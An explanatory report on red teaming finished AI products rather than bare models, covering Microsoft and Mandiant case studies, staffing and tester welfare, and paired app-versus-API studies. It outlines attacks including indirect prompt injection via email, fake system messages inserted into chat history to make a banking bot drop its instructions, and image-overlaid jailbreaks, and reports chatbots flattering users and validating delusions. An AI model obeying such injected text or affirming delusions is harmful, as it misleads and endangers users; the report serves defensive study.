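# Red teaming AI products through their user-facing surfaces

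## What it means to red team a finished AI product

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs play an attacker, or a user in trouble, to find failures. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours for its Cold War simulations, and the US National Security Agency took the practice into computer security in the 1980s.

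A red team can test an AI model or an AI product. A model is the trained network that turns an input into an answer. A product is the whole service a customer uses, which combines the model with its app, instructions, filters, memory, tools and account settings. The ChatGPT phone app, for example, is part of a product. Developers can reach the model more directly through an API, a programming interface that accepts text without the consumer app. API tests are easy to automate. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the published evidence on AI risks comes from these tests, even though more than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week.

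Majumdar and his co-authors complain that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in models. Microsoft's red team also distinguishes models from the "systems" that incorporate them, such as assistants, plugins and apps. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes the team's purpose as imitating real attacks on the end-to-end system.

A surface is any point where the product takes input from a user or an outside source, or returns output to them, such as the text box, the microphone, an uploaded file or a web page the assistant opens. A safeguard is anything meant to prevent harm, including refusals a model learned in training, filters, account rules, warnings and requests for the user's approval.

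### One message through an assistant app

Suppose a tenant opens an assistant app, attaches a PDF of her lease and asks whether the landlord may raise the rent. The client, meaning the app or web page, sends her question and the file to the company's servers. Her account then supplies information she didn't type: her subscription tier, the features the company has switched on for her, any standing instructions she has saved, and perhaps her membership in a trial group that gets a different version from other users.

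Next, the product's operator puts instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) explains that these instructions set the model's guidelines and "personality" and take precedence over what the user types. Persistent memory, which carries information about a user into later conversations, may add that she lost her job in March. A file parser extracts the text from the PDF. That step alone can change the question, because a parser may skip a scanned page or pick up white-on-white text that a human reader wouldn't notice.

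By now the input is many times longer than what she wrote. The product chooses a model to receive it, sometimes automatically. The model may call tools such as a web search, and the results are added to the input as text. An output filter checks the answer and can withhold it. Finally, the display turns what passes the filter into formatted text with links and citations. The order of these steps differs between products, and an agent (an assistant that carries out tasks) may repeat the cycle of running the model and calling tools dozens of times before the user sees anything.

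Most of this is absent when a tester calls the API. Wang and colleagues compare the app and the API layer by layer. With the API, the developer writes a block of data instead of typing into a text box. Account settings, saved instructions and memory are missing unless the developer supplies equivalents. The hidden system prompt is absent by default, and tools are off until someone requests them. The API returns the raw answer, and the tester, rather than the company, controls the sampling settings, which govern how much chance enters the choice of words. The model and the systems that run it remain, but testers usually can't confirm that the model is the same, because companies seldom disclose which exact version an app uses. Wang and colleagues therefore had to match app and API by public names and documentation.

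A tester using the API can check the refusals that the model learned in training, but can learn little about account rules, on-screen warnings or approval requests, because the API does not include them.

### Where a flaw comes from

A tester who sees a bad answer on the screen does not yet know which layer produced it. The tester can usually narrow this down by sending the same text to the model alone and checking whether the failure recurs.

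If a flaw persists when testers query the model directly, it is in the model, and every product built on that model starts out with it. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, tested a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but it often complied when the testers laid the malicious instructions over an image. They used the model's API, so no consumer app could have caused the failure.

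If a failure disappears when the same model is tested through the API, it is a product-level vulnerability, meaning that it needs some part of the product besides the model to occur. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its answers had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products and added that "the API was not impacted". Willison (2026) singled out one of these changes, which was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the product do this on every later turn, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. This is Anthropic's own account, but Anthropic could inspect both the product and the API, which outsiders cannot.

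Another case shows that the phrase "the same text" needs care. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. According to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update had brought obsolete instructions back into the system, where they stayed live for 16 hours. Staff experimented with the instructions and found the lines responsible, which told the bot to match the tone of the thread it was answering. xAI blamed the system prompt and said the underlying model was not at fault, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported. That division is a little too simple, because an instruction to match a thread's tone produces Nazi rhetoric only from a model that will go along with it.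 The definition still fits because it requires only that a part of the product was necessary, not that it was sufficient.

The test therefore works better in two steps. The tester first sends only the user's words, then sends them again with everything the product had assembled around them. A failure that returns only at the second step points to the system prompt, the memory or the parsed file. If it returns at neither step, the tester has to look at tools, filters, display or the choice of model. Outsiders can rarely carry out the second step properly because they do not see the assembled text. At best they have system prompts that others have extracted and shared, which may be incomplete or out of date.

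Red teamers also have to test the model outside the product, because a product can hide a model's flaw. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour in ChatGPT-4o through the API as in the chat app, and the app referred users to help 40 times as often. Something around the model in the app, or a different version of the model, probably prevented some of the harmful behaviour. Such protection lasts only as long as the layer that provides it, and a developer who builds another service on the same API starts without it. Red teamers can't assume that apps are safer, either. The same study found a smaller gap in the opposite direction for ChatGPT-5, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports more flattery in the app than through the API for three of four models.

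### A model trained for one app

The definition gets harder to apply when a company trains a model for a single app. For example, a tutoring service might train its own model on its own lessons, always with the same system prompt, and sell no API. If a pupil persuades the tutor to write her essay, which the rules forbid, it is hard to say whether the flaw is in the model or the product.

The company's engineers can still send her words to the model alone. But the model never runs alone in the product, so the result describes a situation no pupil will encounter. A more useful baseline is the model with its usual prompt. The engineers keep those two together and remove the other parts of the product one at a time.

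The difficulty is general. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) observe that the same system can be an application to one party and a component to another. A content-moderation service looks like a complete application to an outside auditor, a single component to a developer who uses it, and a series of parts to the company that provides it. They also borrow a comparison between a salad, whose ingredients can be picked out, and a blended soup. The tutoring model is like the soup, because training has made the product's purpose part of the model itself.

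The definition still applies in this case but is less useful, because calling something a model flaw mainly serves to warn other products that share the model, and here there are none. A tester outside the company does not know the flaw's origin. Wang and colleagues could not confirm a match between app and API for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so mainstream assistants are closer to this situation than one would expect from their public model names.

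### Who attacks, and whom

A tester can play a hostile user who tries to get something the product's rules forbid. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. The tester can also play an ordinary user who runs into a failure without looking for one, such as a lonely person who talks to the app every night and slowly gets worse advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues include both roles in a red team's work. The ordinary user matters more in product testing than in model testing, because long histories, stored memories and misheard speech all arise from normal use.

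Sometimes the attacker is a third party. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends her a message containing hidden instructions, the assistant follows them, and a malicious link appears in her summary. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the assistant reads on a user's behalf. The user is the victim and has broken no rule. The attack works because the model often fails to separate its operator's instructions from the material it is supposed to process. But the harm also requires a product that fetches her email and displays the link, so indirect prompt injection usually counts as a product-level vulnerability that relies on a model flaw.

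Testers commonly report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result under a stated test design. The rate depends partly on how many tries the design allows. If an attack works on 5% of single attempts and attempts are independent, an attacker who may try ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In a product, the tester also has to decide whether to count a success when the model produces the forbidden text or only when that text gets past the filter and reaches the screen. Comparing the app with the API requires rates too, because answers vary from run to run, and a single failure in the app and a single clean reply from the API may differ only by chance.

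### The missing middle

Even a careful audit can miss the layers between the user and the model. Neumann and Singh (2025) argue in *Caught in the Cascade* that auditors have concentrated on two endpoints. Some measure what a model can do on standard tests, while others judge a deployed application by its output. Memory, system prompts, knowledge bases and filters lie between the two, and researchers mostly study them one at a time. Neumann and Singh call this gap the missing middle.

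Their example is a mental-health chatbot to which someone writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The memory layer retrieves recent messages about deadlines and late nights. The chatbot's therapeutic guidelines then select a workplace counselling protocol, and the safety filter combines these signals and escalates the case as possible burnout. No layer malfunctioned, but a passing remark has become a high-priority case. A model audit would show that the model recognises distress, and an application audit would record the escalation, but neither would explain how one led to the other.

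The example is hypothetical, and the paper argues a position without measuring how often such chains occur. The claim that audits "miss" the middle is also too broad, because an application audit does exercise those layers, and their effects can show up in its results. In their 2026 paper, Neumann and Singh say more precisely that such an audit may capture that something happened without showing why. It can also overlook parts that become active only under certain conditions, such as a memory that is retrieved only when a particular subject comes up.

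Responsibility is similarly divided. The model's developer trains the refusals, another company may write the system prompt, the user sets preferences, and each typically sees only the part it controls. An outside red team can demonstrate a failure through the interface, but identifying the layer that caused it generally requires the ability to switch layers off, as xAI's staff did with Grok's instructions. Publishing the layers would help auditors, though Neumann and Singh concede it could also help attackers.

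Evidence about products accordingly comes from several kinds of study, which answer different questions.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Red teams' own reports | What did testers with inside access try, and what did they find? |
| Paired tests of app and API | Does the same text lead to a different outcome by the two routes? |
| Matched requests, typed, spoken or uploaded | Does the form of a request change the outcome when its content stays the same? |
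| Case reports of attacks | Can a particular attack work on a live product at all? |
| Stage-by-stage memory experiments | Does an attack on memory fail at storage, at recall or at use? |
| Simulated and real long conversations | Do safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on? |
| Surveys of assistants built by users | How common is a weakness among chatbots that customers configure and share? |
| Test-account audits of image and video generators | What will the service produce for an account of a given kind? |
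| Studies of people approving an agent's actions | Do users notice a harmful action when the product asks them to confirm it? |
| Repeated tests across clients, regions and updates | Does a result hold on another device, in another country or a month later? |

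## How product red teams work, by their own reports

One of the fullest public records of product red teaming comes from Microsoft, which set up its AI Red Team in 2018. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft report that the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. The products included bare models as well as copilots (Microsoft's word for assistants), plugins and other apps. In 2021 the team mostly looked for conventional security vulnerabilities. Harmful content took up more of its work after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and Microsoft launched its own chatbot, Bing Chat, in February 2023.

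The team breaks each attack into five parts. The system is the product or model under test, and the actor is the person the testers imitate. The techniques are what the testers do, the weakness is the flaw that makes the attack work, and the impact is the harm that follows. Impacts include security harms, such as stolen data, and safety harms, such as hate speech. Recording weakness and impact separately helps because one attack can cause several harms and one weakness may need more than one repair.

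### One exercise from start to finish

One of the team's published cases is about an application that used generative AI to process video. The account is brief, so some of the stages described here come from other operations.

Bullwinkel and colleagues start by identifying possible harms, based on what the system can do and where people will use it, then work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause them. For the video application, the harm was an outsider gaining access to internal resources. The setting matters because the same model might write stories in one product and summarise patient records in another, where a mistake is far more serious. Knowing what the system can do also rules out some tests, such as giving encoded instructions to a small model that cannot read encoded text.

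Next the testers map the surfaces. In this case they scanned the services behind the application and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for converting video. It had a well-known type of flaw, server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a server send network requests for them. Agents give testers more to map. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists misused tools, escalating permissions, poisoned memories and interference between agents among the risks its product teams now look for.

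The red team chooses testers according to the harm being tested. Testing an old video component requires someone trained in ordinary software security. For operations on how chatbots answer people in distress, the team has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable answers from risky ones.

In this simple attack, the testers uploaded a specially made video file and checked whether the reply revealed details of internal resources. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic methods often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, and that the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several parts of a product. In another operation, testers got a system to reveal the names of internal functions, used hidden instructions to produce a script that called those functions, then ran the script to extract private data.

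The testers then have to reproduce the failure. A flaw like the one in FFmpeg usually behaves the same way every time, but a model's output varies, so in one test of an image generator the team sent each prompt 50 times. Even 50 attempts can miss a rare failure. If a prompt produces a bad result 2% of the time, the chance that 50 independent attempts produce no bad results is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

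Microsoft grades severity with its Bug Bar, a published list of categories and severity levels for AI security flaws and harmful content. Security flaws are easier to grade than harmful content because testers can usually explain them and trace their consequences. Deciding whether a reply is harmful depends more on judgement and on a detailed written policy. Bullwinkel and colleagues also think the same harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it.

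The red team identifies risks and leaves the product team to repair them. In the video case, the product team updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The published case mentions no retest. Microsoft did run repeated rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 language models, though these are not finished products. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track every issue and verify that each repair has not created a new problem, and they argue that red teaming is only a performance otherwise.

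### Flaws in the ordinary software

Sending text to the bare model could never have revealed the old copy of FFmpeg, because FFmpeg is not part of the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a similar flaw in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. Outside researchers found that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from the lengths of the pieces the service sent them in. The fix was to transmit data more safely, and no change to the model would have helped.

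Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found more serious flaws in a banking chatbot that had not yet gone live. In *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications*, Daniels and Muneer (2026) report that Mandiant's testers found an exposed API endpoint, an address at which the application accepted requests. They could use it to slip commands into the database, a decades-old attack known as SQL injection, and take remote control of the database server.

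The second flaw involved the chat history. With each new message, the customer's device sent the earlier conversation back to the bank's server in a form that was easy to edit. Mandiant's testers inserted false messages that appeared to come from the system. The model treated them as genuine and stopped following its original instructions, and the testers could then make unauthorised account changes. Daniels and Muneer recommend that the server sign the history cryptographically, so that it can detect tampering, and discard any system message that arrives from the user's side.

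The model contributed to this second failure by treating the false history as real. Testing the model alone could have revealed that tendency, but not that the bank's application let customers rewrite the history or that the model's output could change an account. The case shows that these flaws can occur together in a product a bank was preparing to release. It doesn't show how common they are, because it covers one unnamed application and comes from a company that sells such assessments.

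### Ways of staffing a red team

An in-house team has the easiest access to engineers, source code and unreleased products. Microsoft says its own team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, which it describes as a 1.5-fold increase on the year before. But familiarity with a system can also limit what testers find. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people who do red teaming in China or work close to it. One said that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines, and so run into the defences the developers have prepared.

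Hired specialists can be more independent of the developers and bring knowledge that the company lacks. In the year its report covers, Microsoft worked with ten firms that have general red-teaming expertise and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The client still decides which product the specialists test, how long they have and, in most cases, what becomes public.

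A company that runs a bounty pays outside researchers for each valid flaw they report. Microsoft (2025) offered a 50% bonus for critical flaws in a contest that covered Copilot among other products, and let entrants attend training by its AI Red Team. Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026 across all its bounty programmes, not just those for AI (eSecurity Planet, *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*). That is about $7,900 per report. A bounty attracts people the company would never have thought to hire, but few of them will look for flaws that earn no reward, such as advice that gets gradually worse over weeks of conversation.

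Crowds offer variety more than technical skill. One of Ren's interviewees described a company that recruits especially aggressive users and places them among its professional testers. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) propose that governments and other public bodies work with developers to organise red-teaming exercises open to the public. They argue that in-house teams often know too much about the system, rely on the developer's own categories of harm and lack diversity.

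They base the proposal on three exercises from late 2024. They ran the first with NIST, the US standards institute. It was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for the second exercise, which covered office software and took place at a security conference. The third, run with a Singapore government agency, tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

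Such exercises can show companies problems that their own staff would not recognise. Kennedy and colleagues describe how they designed the exercises but do not give failure rates. In the office-software exercise, the owners had volunteered their products. Participants used a dedicated testing interface, so account settings, approval prompts and other parts of the customer's version may not have been tested. Organisers could include these parts by giving participants ordinary customer accounts.

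In July 2026 Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* introduced another arrangement, the External Red Team Alliance. The company had given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents and was still recruiting a separate network of specialists to join its operations. NYU (2026) reported that one of its research groups received $25,000. The gifts have no conditions, which protects the researchers' independence but also means that the laboratories don't have to test Microsoft products. The specialist network therefore matters more for product testing.

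### Specialist knowledge and automation

Majumdar and colleagues argue that a red team needs several professions. Engineers can look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts can spot conflicts with regulation, ethicists can question the values built into the product, and specialists in the product's field can judge what would happen in real use. They also want these people involved from the first discussion of whether to build the product. They did not test mixed teams against technical ones, but the practical cases give their proposal some support.

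Microsoft had more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, rate its Copilot Health service for clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. The product team ran separate red-teaming exercises. Language is harder to cover. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a Phi-3.5 model in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found that its refusals carried over surprisingly well, but they leave open whether this holds for languages with less training data. For child safety, Microsoft reports that the team responsible for its image generator carried out a focused review, and the company has separately consulted teenagers through a youth council. Product teams get legal knowledge mainly from a central catalogue of legal and policy risks, which they use in their assessments.

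Experts cannot stand in for users. One of Ren's interviewees worked on a therapy chatbot that used standard questionnaires supplied by psychologists. The questionnaires were sound, but users became confused or impatient when the chatbot sent them, so the company had to shorten them. The psychologists, despite knowing their patients, did not know how people behave with a chatbot.

Automation lets a team try more attacks. Microsoft's open-source program PyRIT generates variations of a prompt, converts prompts into other encodings, runs multi-step attacks and scores the replies. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026) says security researchers mainly use PyRIT to find flaws after a system is built. RAMPART, a newer tool built on PyRIT, lets developers repeat tests regularly and check whether the product still meets its stated safety claims.

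Scoring is the weak point of automated red teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model can recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content well enough but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, so they rely on experts for those subjects. Microsoft's researchers have since identified significant validity gaps in common red-teaming measures and in the use of one model to judge another. Among Ren's interviewees, 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. Some called them inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One tester did save labour by using ChatGPT to rewrite a single piece of misinformation into many versions, but did not leave the judgement to software.

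### The power to delay a launch

A red team that finds a serious flaw usually needs someone else to act on it. At Microsoft, experts advise on new AI products and features, and assessment teams review the test results before release. The company reports nearly 2,500 such reviews between July 2025 and June 2026. In its chapter on releases, it does not say who can veto a launch or how many launches the reviews have delayed.

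Red teaming appears less orderly in the interviews from China. Eleven participants told Ren and colleagues that it began only after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes came just before release. By then, a basic design flaw is expensive to fix. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the defenders should win. Another team broke into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors, and was then ordered to stop. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which was in the system's architecture.

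*PersonaTeaming* (2026) similarly notes that industry red teaming competes for time within release cycles. In one of Ren's cases, pressure came from outside the company when early tests showed that a virtual try-on app did not meet the standard for release on Apple's App Store. Outside requirements can also narrow the work. A specialist who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat any of them. Such a test may satisfy a regulator but miss harms that don't involve the listed words.

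These accounts come from a small group of people with an average age of 26, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience. The researchers recruited some of them through other participants. The accounts show that managers sometimes suppress findings, but not how often, and practices may differ at larger companies or in other countries.

### The effect of the work on testers

Red teamers repeatedly read disturbing material, as content moderators do. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that red teamers also face the strain of playing roles and helping to create the material. A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot will encourage abuse may have to write as the abuser for an hour.

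There is little direct evidence on the consequences. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who work with potentially harmful content and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red teaming, and most of these also did other content work, so the results are better evidence about moderators and data labellers than about red teamers.

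In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Koreans who had suffered prejudice as students or graduates of regional universities to elicit that prejudice from language models. They measured participants' mood and self-esteem before and after. Participants used their experience of discrimination to find biased answers. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, but also a stronger sense of agency from protecting others. Each person attended one session of two to two and a half hours, and the researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. The study can't show the effects of months of this work, or the effects on people who hadn't been screened.

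Most companies in Ren's study offered no formal psychological support. One woman said managers had gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women after men complained or left. Bullwinkel and colleagues want testers to have mental-health support and to be able to stop when they need to. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) also recommends warnings, breaks and a choice of topics. These measures cost little, but a choice of topics helps only if the topics testers refuse don't go to junior colleagues instead.

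### Legal protection for outsiders

An outsider who tests a live product without an invitation often has to break its terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. The company can then close the tester's account or threaten legal action. It can also permit testing through a bounty program, but it decides which products and flaws the program covers.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) calls for a set of duties for testers and companies, including legal protection for testers who act in good faith. Testers would respect agreed limits and disclose what they find, and companies would accept reports and keep testers informed of progress. Timelines for repair and publication would be settled in advance.

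A researcher's jailbreak and an attacker's can look identical in the company's logs, so a law that protected anyone who claimed to be doing research would also give attackers an excuse. If companies decided case by case, they could exclude their critics. Basing protection on conduct avoids part of this problem, because others can check afterwards whether the tester took customers' data or reported the flaw promptly. But an automated system could still close the account halfway through a test, so outsiders need continued access as well as protection from lawsuits.

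### What the companies' reports leave out

Microsoft's 2025 account contains five case studies that the team chose from more than 80 operations to illustrate its lessons. In four of them, the testers began with access to a model through its API. The video application is the only case in which the flaw was in the software around the model. The published cases therefore contain less about finished products than readers might expect from the paper's title, although the team clearly tested many such products.

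There is also no reliable way to calculate coverage, the share of releases that the red team examined. Dividing the 100 or so operations of 2025 by the nearly 2,500 release reviews gives about 4%, but the two figures cover different periods, one operation may include several products, and a review may concern a single feature. Microsoft also reserves its red team for novel and high-impact cases, so a low share could reflect sensible priorities rather than a serious gap, and the published totals are not enough to tell which.

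Descriptions of results are often vague too. Before releasing Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, Microsoft tested it against jailbreaks and hidden instructions and reported "a higher degree of resistance". It gave no success rate and did not say what the resistance was higher than. For its MAI-Image-2 image generator, it reported manually reviewing more than 2,000 images but said only that very few were potentially harmful.

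Companies have reasons to be discreet, since disclosing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers and publishing a failure can damage a company's reputation. Researchers can seldom watch the work, so they have relied largely on interviews. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on 22 interviews with practitioners and gives restricted access as one reason for interviewing. Anonymous interviewees can describe failures that their employers would not publish, but readers can't check these accounts against test records.

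Microsoft gives more detail about the problems outsiders report than about those its own red team finds. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In its breakdown of cases, 28% were not vulnerabilities, 13% involved harm from AI output, and staff could not reproduce 4.5%. Microsoft also published the total number of red team operations that year, but no comparable breakdown of their findings.

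## Paired tests of the app and the API

Outsiders rarely see a company's red-team records, but they can send the same questions to its app and its API and compare the answers. Because both receive the same questions in this paired test, a difference in results must come from something else, which is difficult to identify.

### How a paired test works

Wang and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled of these tests between March and May 2026. They opened new accounts with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, used one subscription plan per company, and switched off chat history and memory so that earlier conversations could not affect the answers. They also turned off web search and other tools. They could not do this for Gemini, so they began every Gemini question with a request not to search, in both the app and the API.

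Each trial ran in a new browser profile without stored cookies. A program opened a new chat for every question, waited until all the app and API sessions were ready, and then sent the question to all of them within seconds. Otherwise, an update between the two answers could be mistaken for a difference between the app and the API. One app turned long pasted questions into file attachments, so the program entered the text without pasting. The researchers then converted the app's replies to plain text and scored both sets of answers with the same software.

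A looser comparison shows why these controls matter. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to models through APIs, and had 15 volunteers give the same questionnaires to chatbots in their own accounts. The apps had memory, and the volunteers had used them for more than six months. Any difference between an app's answers and the API's could therefore come from the app itself or from what it had stored about its user. This design suits a study of how chatbots adapt to people, but not a comparison of the app and the API.

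Strict controls also narrow what a test covers. Wang and colleagues removed as many of the app's extra layers as they could, so they did not test the product that a customer uses with memory and search on.

### Lower scores in the app

The researchers used nine benchmarks, which are sets of questions with agreed answers. Six cover general abilities such as school science and arithmetic, and three cover social stereotypes, factual knowledge and flattery. The flattery test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each conflict appears twice, told once from each side, and a model fails if it sides with the writer both times. The researchers put every question to seven systems five times through the app and five times through the API, which produced about 102,000 answers.

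Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse in the app on average, by 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). The gap varied widely between benchmarks, from under half a point on school science to nearly 12 points on flattery. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided flattery in 72.6% of the paired posts through the API but in only 44.2% through the app. In a few cases the app did better. For example, GPT 5.3 Instant relied on stereotypes less often in the app.

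Answers also varied more in the app. In pairs of runs on the same question, both answers were right or both were wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the app. A red teamer who tries an attack once is therefore a little more likely to get an unrepresentative result in the app.

The team also ranked the seven systems by their app scores and by their API scores, then compared the two orders using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks. It was 0.96 for factual knowledge, where API scores ranged from 14% to 63%, but only 0.11 for a test of academic subjects, where every system scored between about 92% and 96% and a gap of two or three points was enough to change the order.

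Wang and colleagues compare the loss in the app to "downgrading a full model version". The loss is about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant, which they measured as 4.5 points on average, ignoring which of the two was better. But the newer version did worse on eight of the nine benchmarks, so going back a version would usually have raised the score on these tests.

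The study provides little evidence about refusals. The researchers excluded refusals and other unreadable answers from the scoring, though these were only about 0.1% of the total. Ordinary exam questions seldom trigger a safeguard, so the 3.4-point gap in accuracy does not show how the app and the API would differ on dangerous requests.

### Trying to reproduce the app through the API

If testers could find settings that make the API behave like the app, they could keep using the API and get results that hold for the app. Wang and colleagues tried three kinds of setting.

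They began with the hidden system prompt. The researchers added publicly shared copies to their API requests for five of the seven systems. Repeat agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the app's 94.8%. This suggests that the hidden prompt accounts for much of the extra variation. But the average size of the accuracy gap hardly moved, from 6.5 points to 6.4. (The 45 gaps listed in the paper average about 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, so the authors presumably averaged in another way, but the gap does not close by either calculation.)

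The individual results are more informative than the average. With the added prompt, GPT 5.3 Instant's score on a sentence-completion test fell from 88% to 63%, although the app scored 91%. Gemini 3 Flash Fast's score on flattery fell from 86% to 56%, well below the app's 67%. The copied prompts clearly had strong effects, but often didn't reproduce the app's results. They may have been out of date or incomplete, or some other part of the app may have offset their effects.

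The team next varied the sampling settings, and accuracy did not change significantly in any of the eight comparisons. Changing how long the model reasoned before answering changed accuracy significantly in one of eight comparisons, by 2.2 points. However, to save money, the team ran these trials on only two benchmarks, and neither was among those with the largest gaps.

The largest gap outside the flattery test was on a test of common-sense pronoun questions, where GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in the app. Less reasoning in the app might explain part of the gap, but GPT 5.4 scored 85% through the API with reasoning switched off, so the app should have scored above 75% even without reasoning.

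### What outsiders cannot observe

The table follows the layers that Wang and colleagues list between a user's question and the answer.

| Layer | What the researchers did | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Typed message | Sent identical plain text | Any processing inside the app |
| Account | Kept one plan per company and compared accounts | Undisclosed trial groups |
| History and memory | Switched them off and used new browser profiles | Other signals from the session |
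| System prompt | Added publicly circulated copies to API requests | The current full text |
| Sampling and reasoning | Varied the API's settings | The settings the app uses |
| Tools | Disabled them, or asked Gemini not to search | Whether Gemini always complied |
| Filters and display | Stripped formatting from the replies | Filtering before a reply reaches the screen |
| Servers | Sent requests at the same time | How the company runs the model for each route |
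| Model | Matched public names and documentation | The exact version behind the app |

The account check compared three accounts per company on the stereotype questions. Claude's scores were almost the same across its three accounts, as were Gemini's. One ChatGPT account scored 90.7% and the other two about 94%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Companies might still treat some accounts differently, but on this evidence the effect is not large.

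The paper's main text describes a new chat for every question, but an appendix describes 200 questions sent one after another in a single session, with the earlier ones still in view. The researchers repeated the test with isolated questions for two systems. Claude Haiku scored 83.1% instead of 84.0%, and ChatGPT Instant scored 93.7% instead of 93.9%, so the inconsistency probably doesn't matter for this benchmark.

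### Long conversations by both routes

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared ChatGPT's app and API over 20-turn conversations on conspiracy theories, delusions and similar subjects. The team tried 14 opening messages with both ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the app and the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking. Research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT's temporary chats by hand.

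Only the opening message was the same in the app and the API. Kimi K2, the simulated user, then replied to whatever ChatGPT had written, so a slightly more encouraging first answer could lead to a very different conversation. This makes the comparison more realistic but less tightly controlled than Wang's.

Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply. They marked each instance of four harmful behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the researchers added up the ratings for each turn and averaged the totals. The human graders' averages, with standard errors in brackets, were as follows.

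| Model and route | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour | Referral to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| ChatGPT-4o, app | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.37) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) | 1.50 (0.44) |
| ChatGPT-5, app | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) | 0.85 (0.27) |

For ChatGPT-4o, the app was safer than the API on all three measures. The fortyfold difference in referrals to help is imprecise because the API's rate was close to zero and the app's rate is uncertain. A more reliable conclusion is that the API version almost never suggested help, while the app sometimes did.

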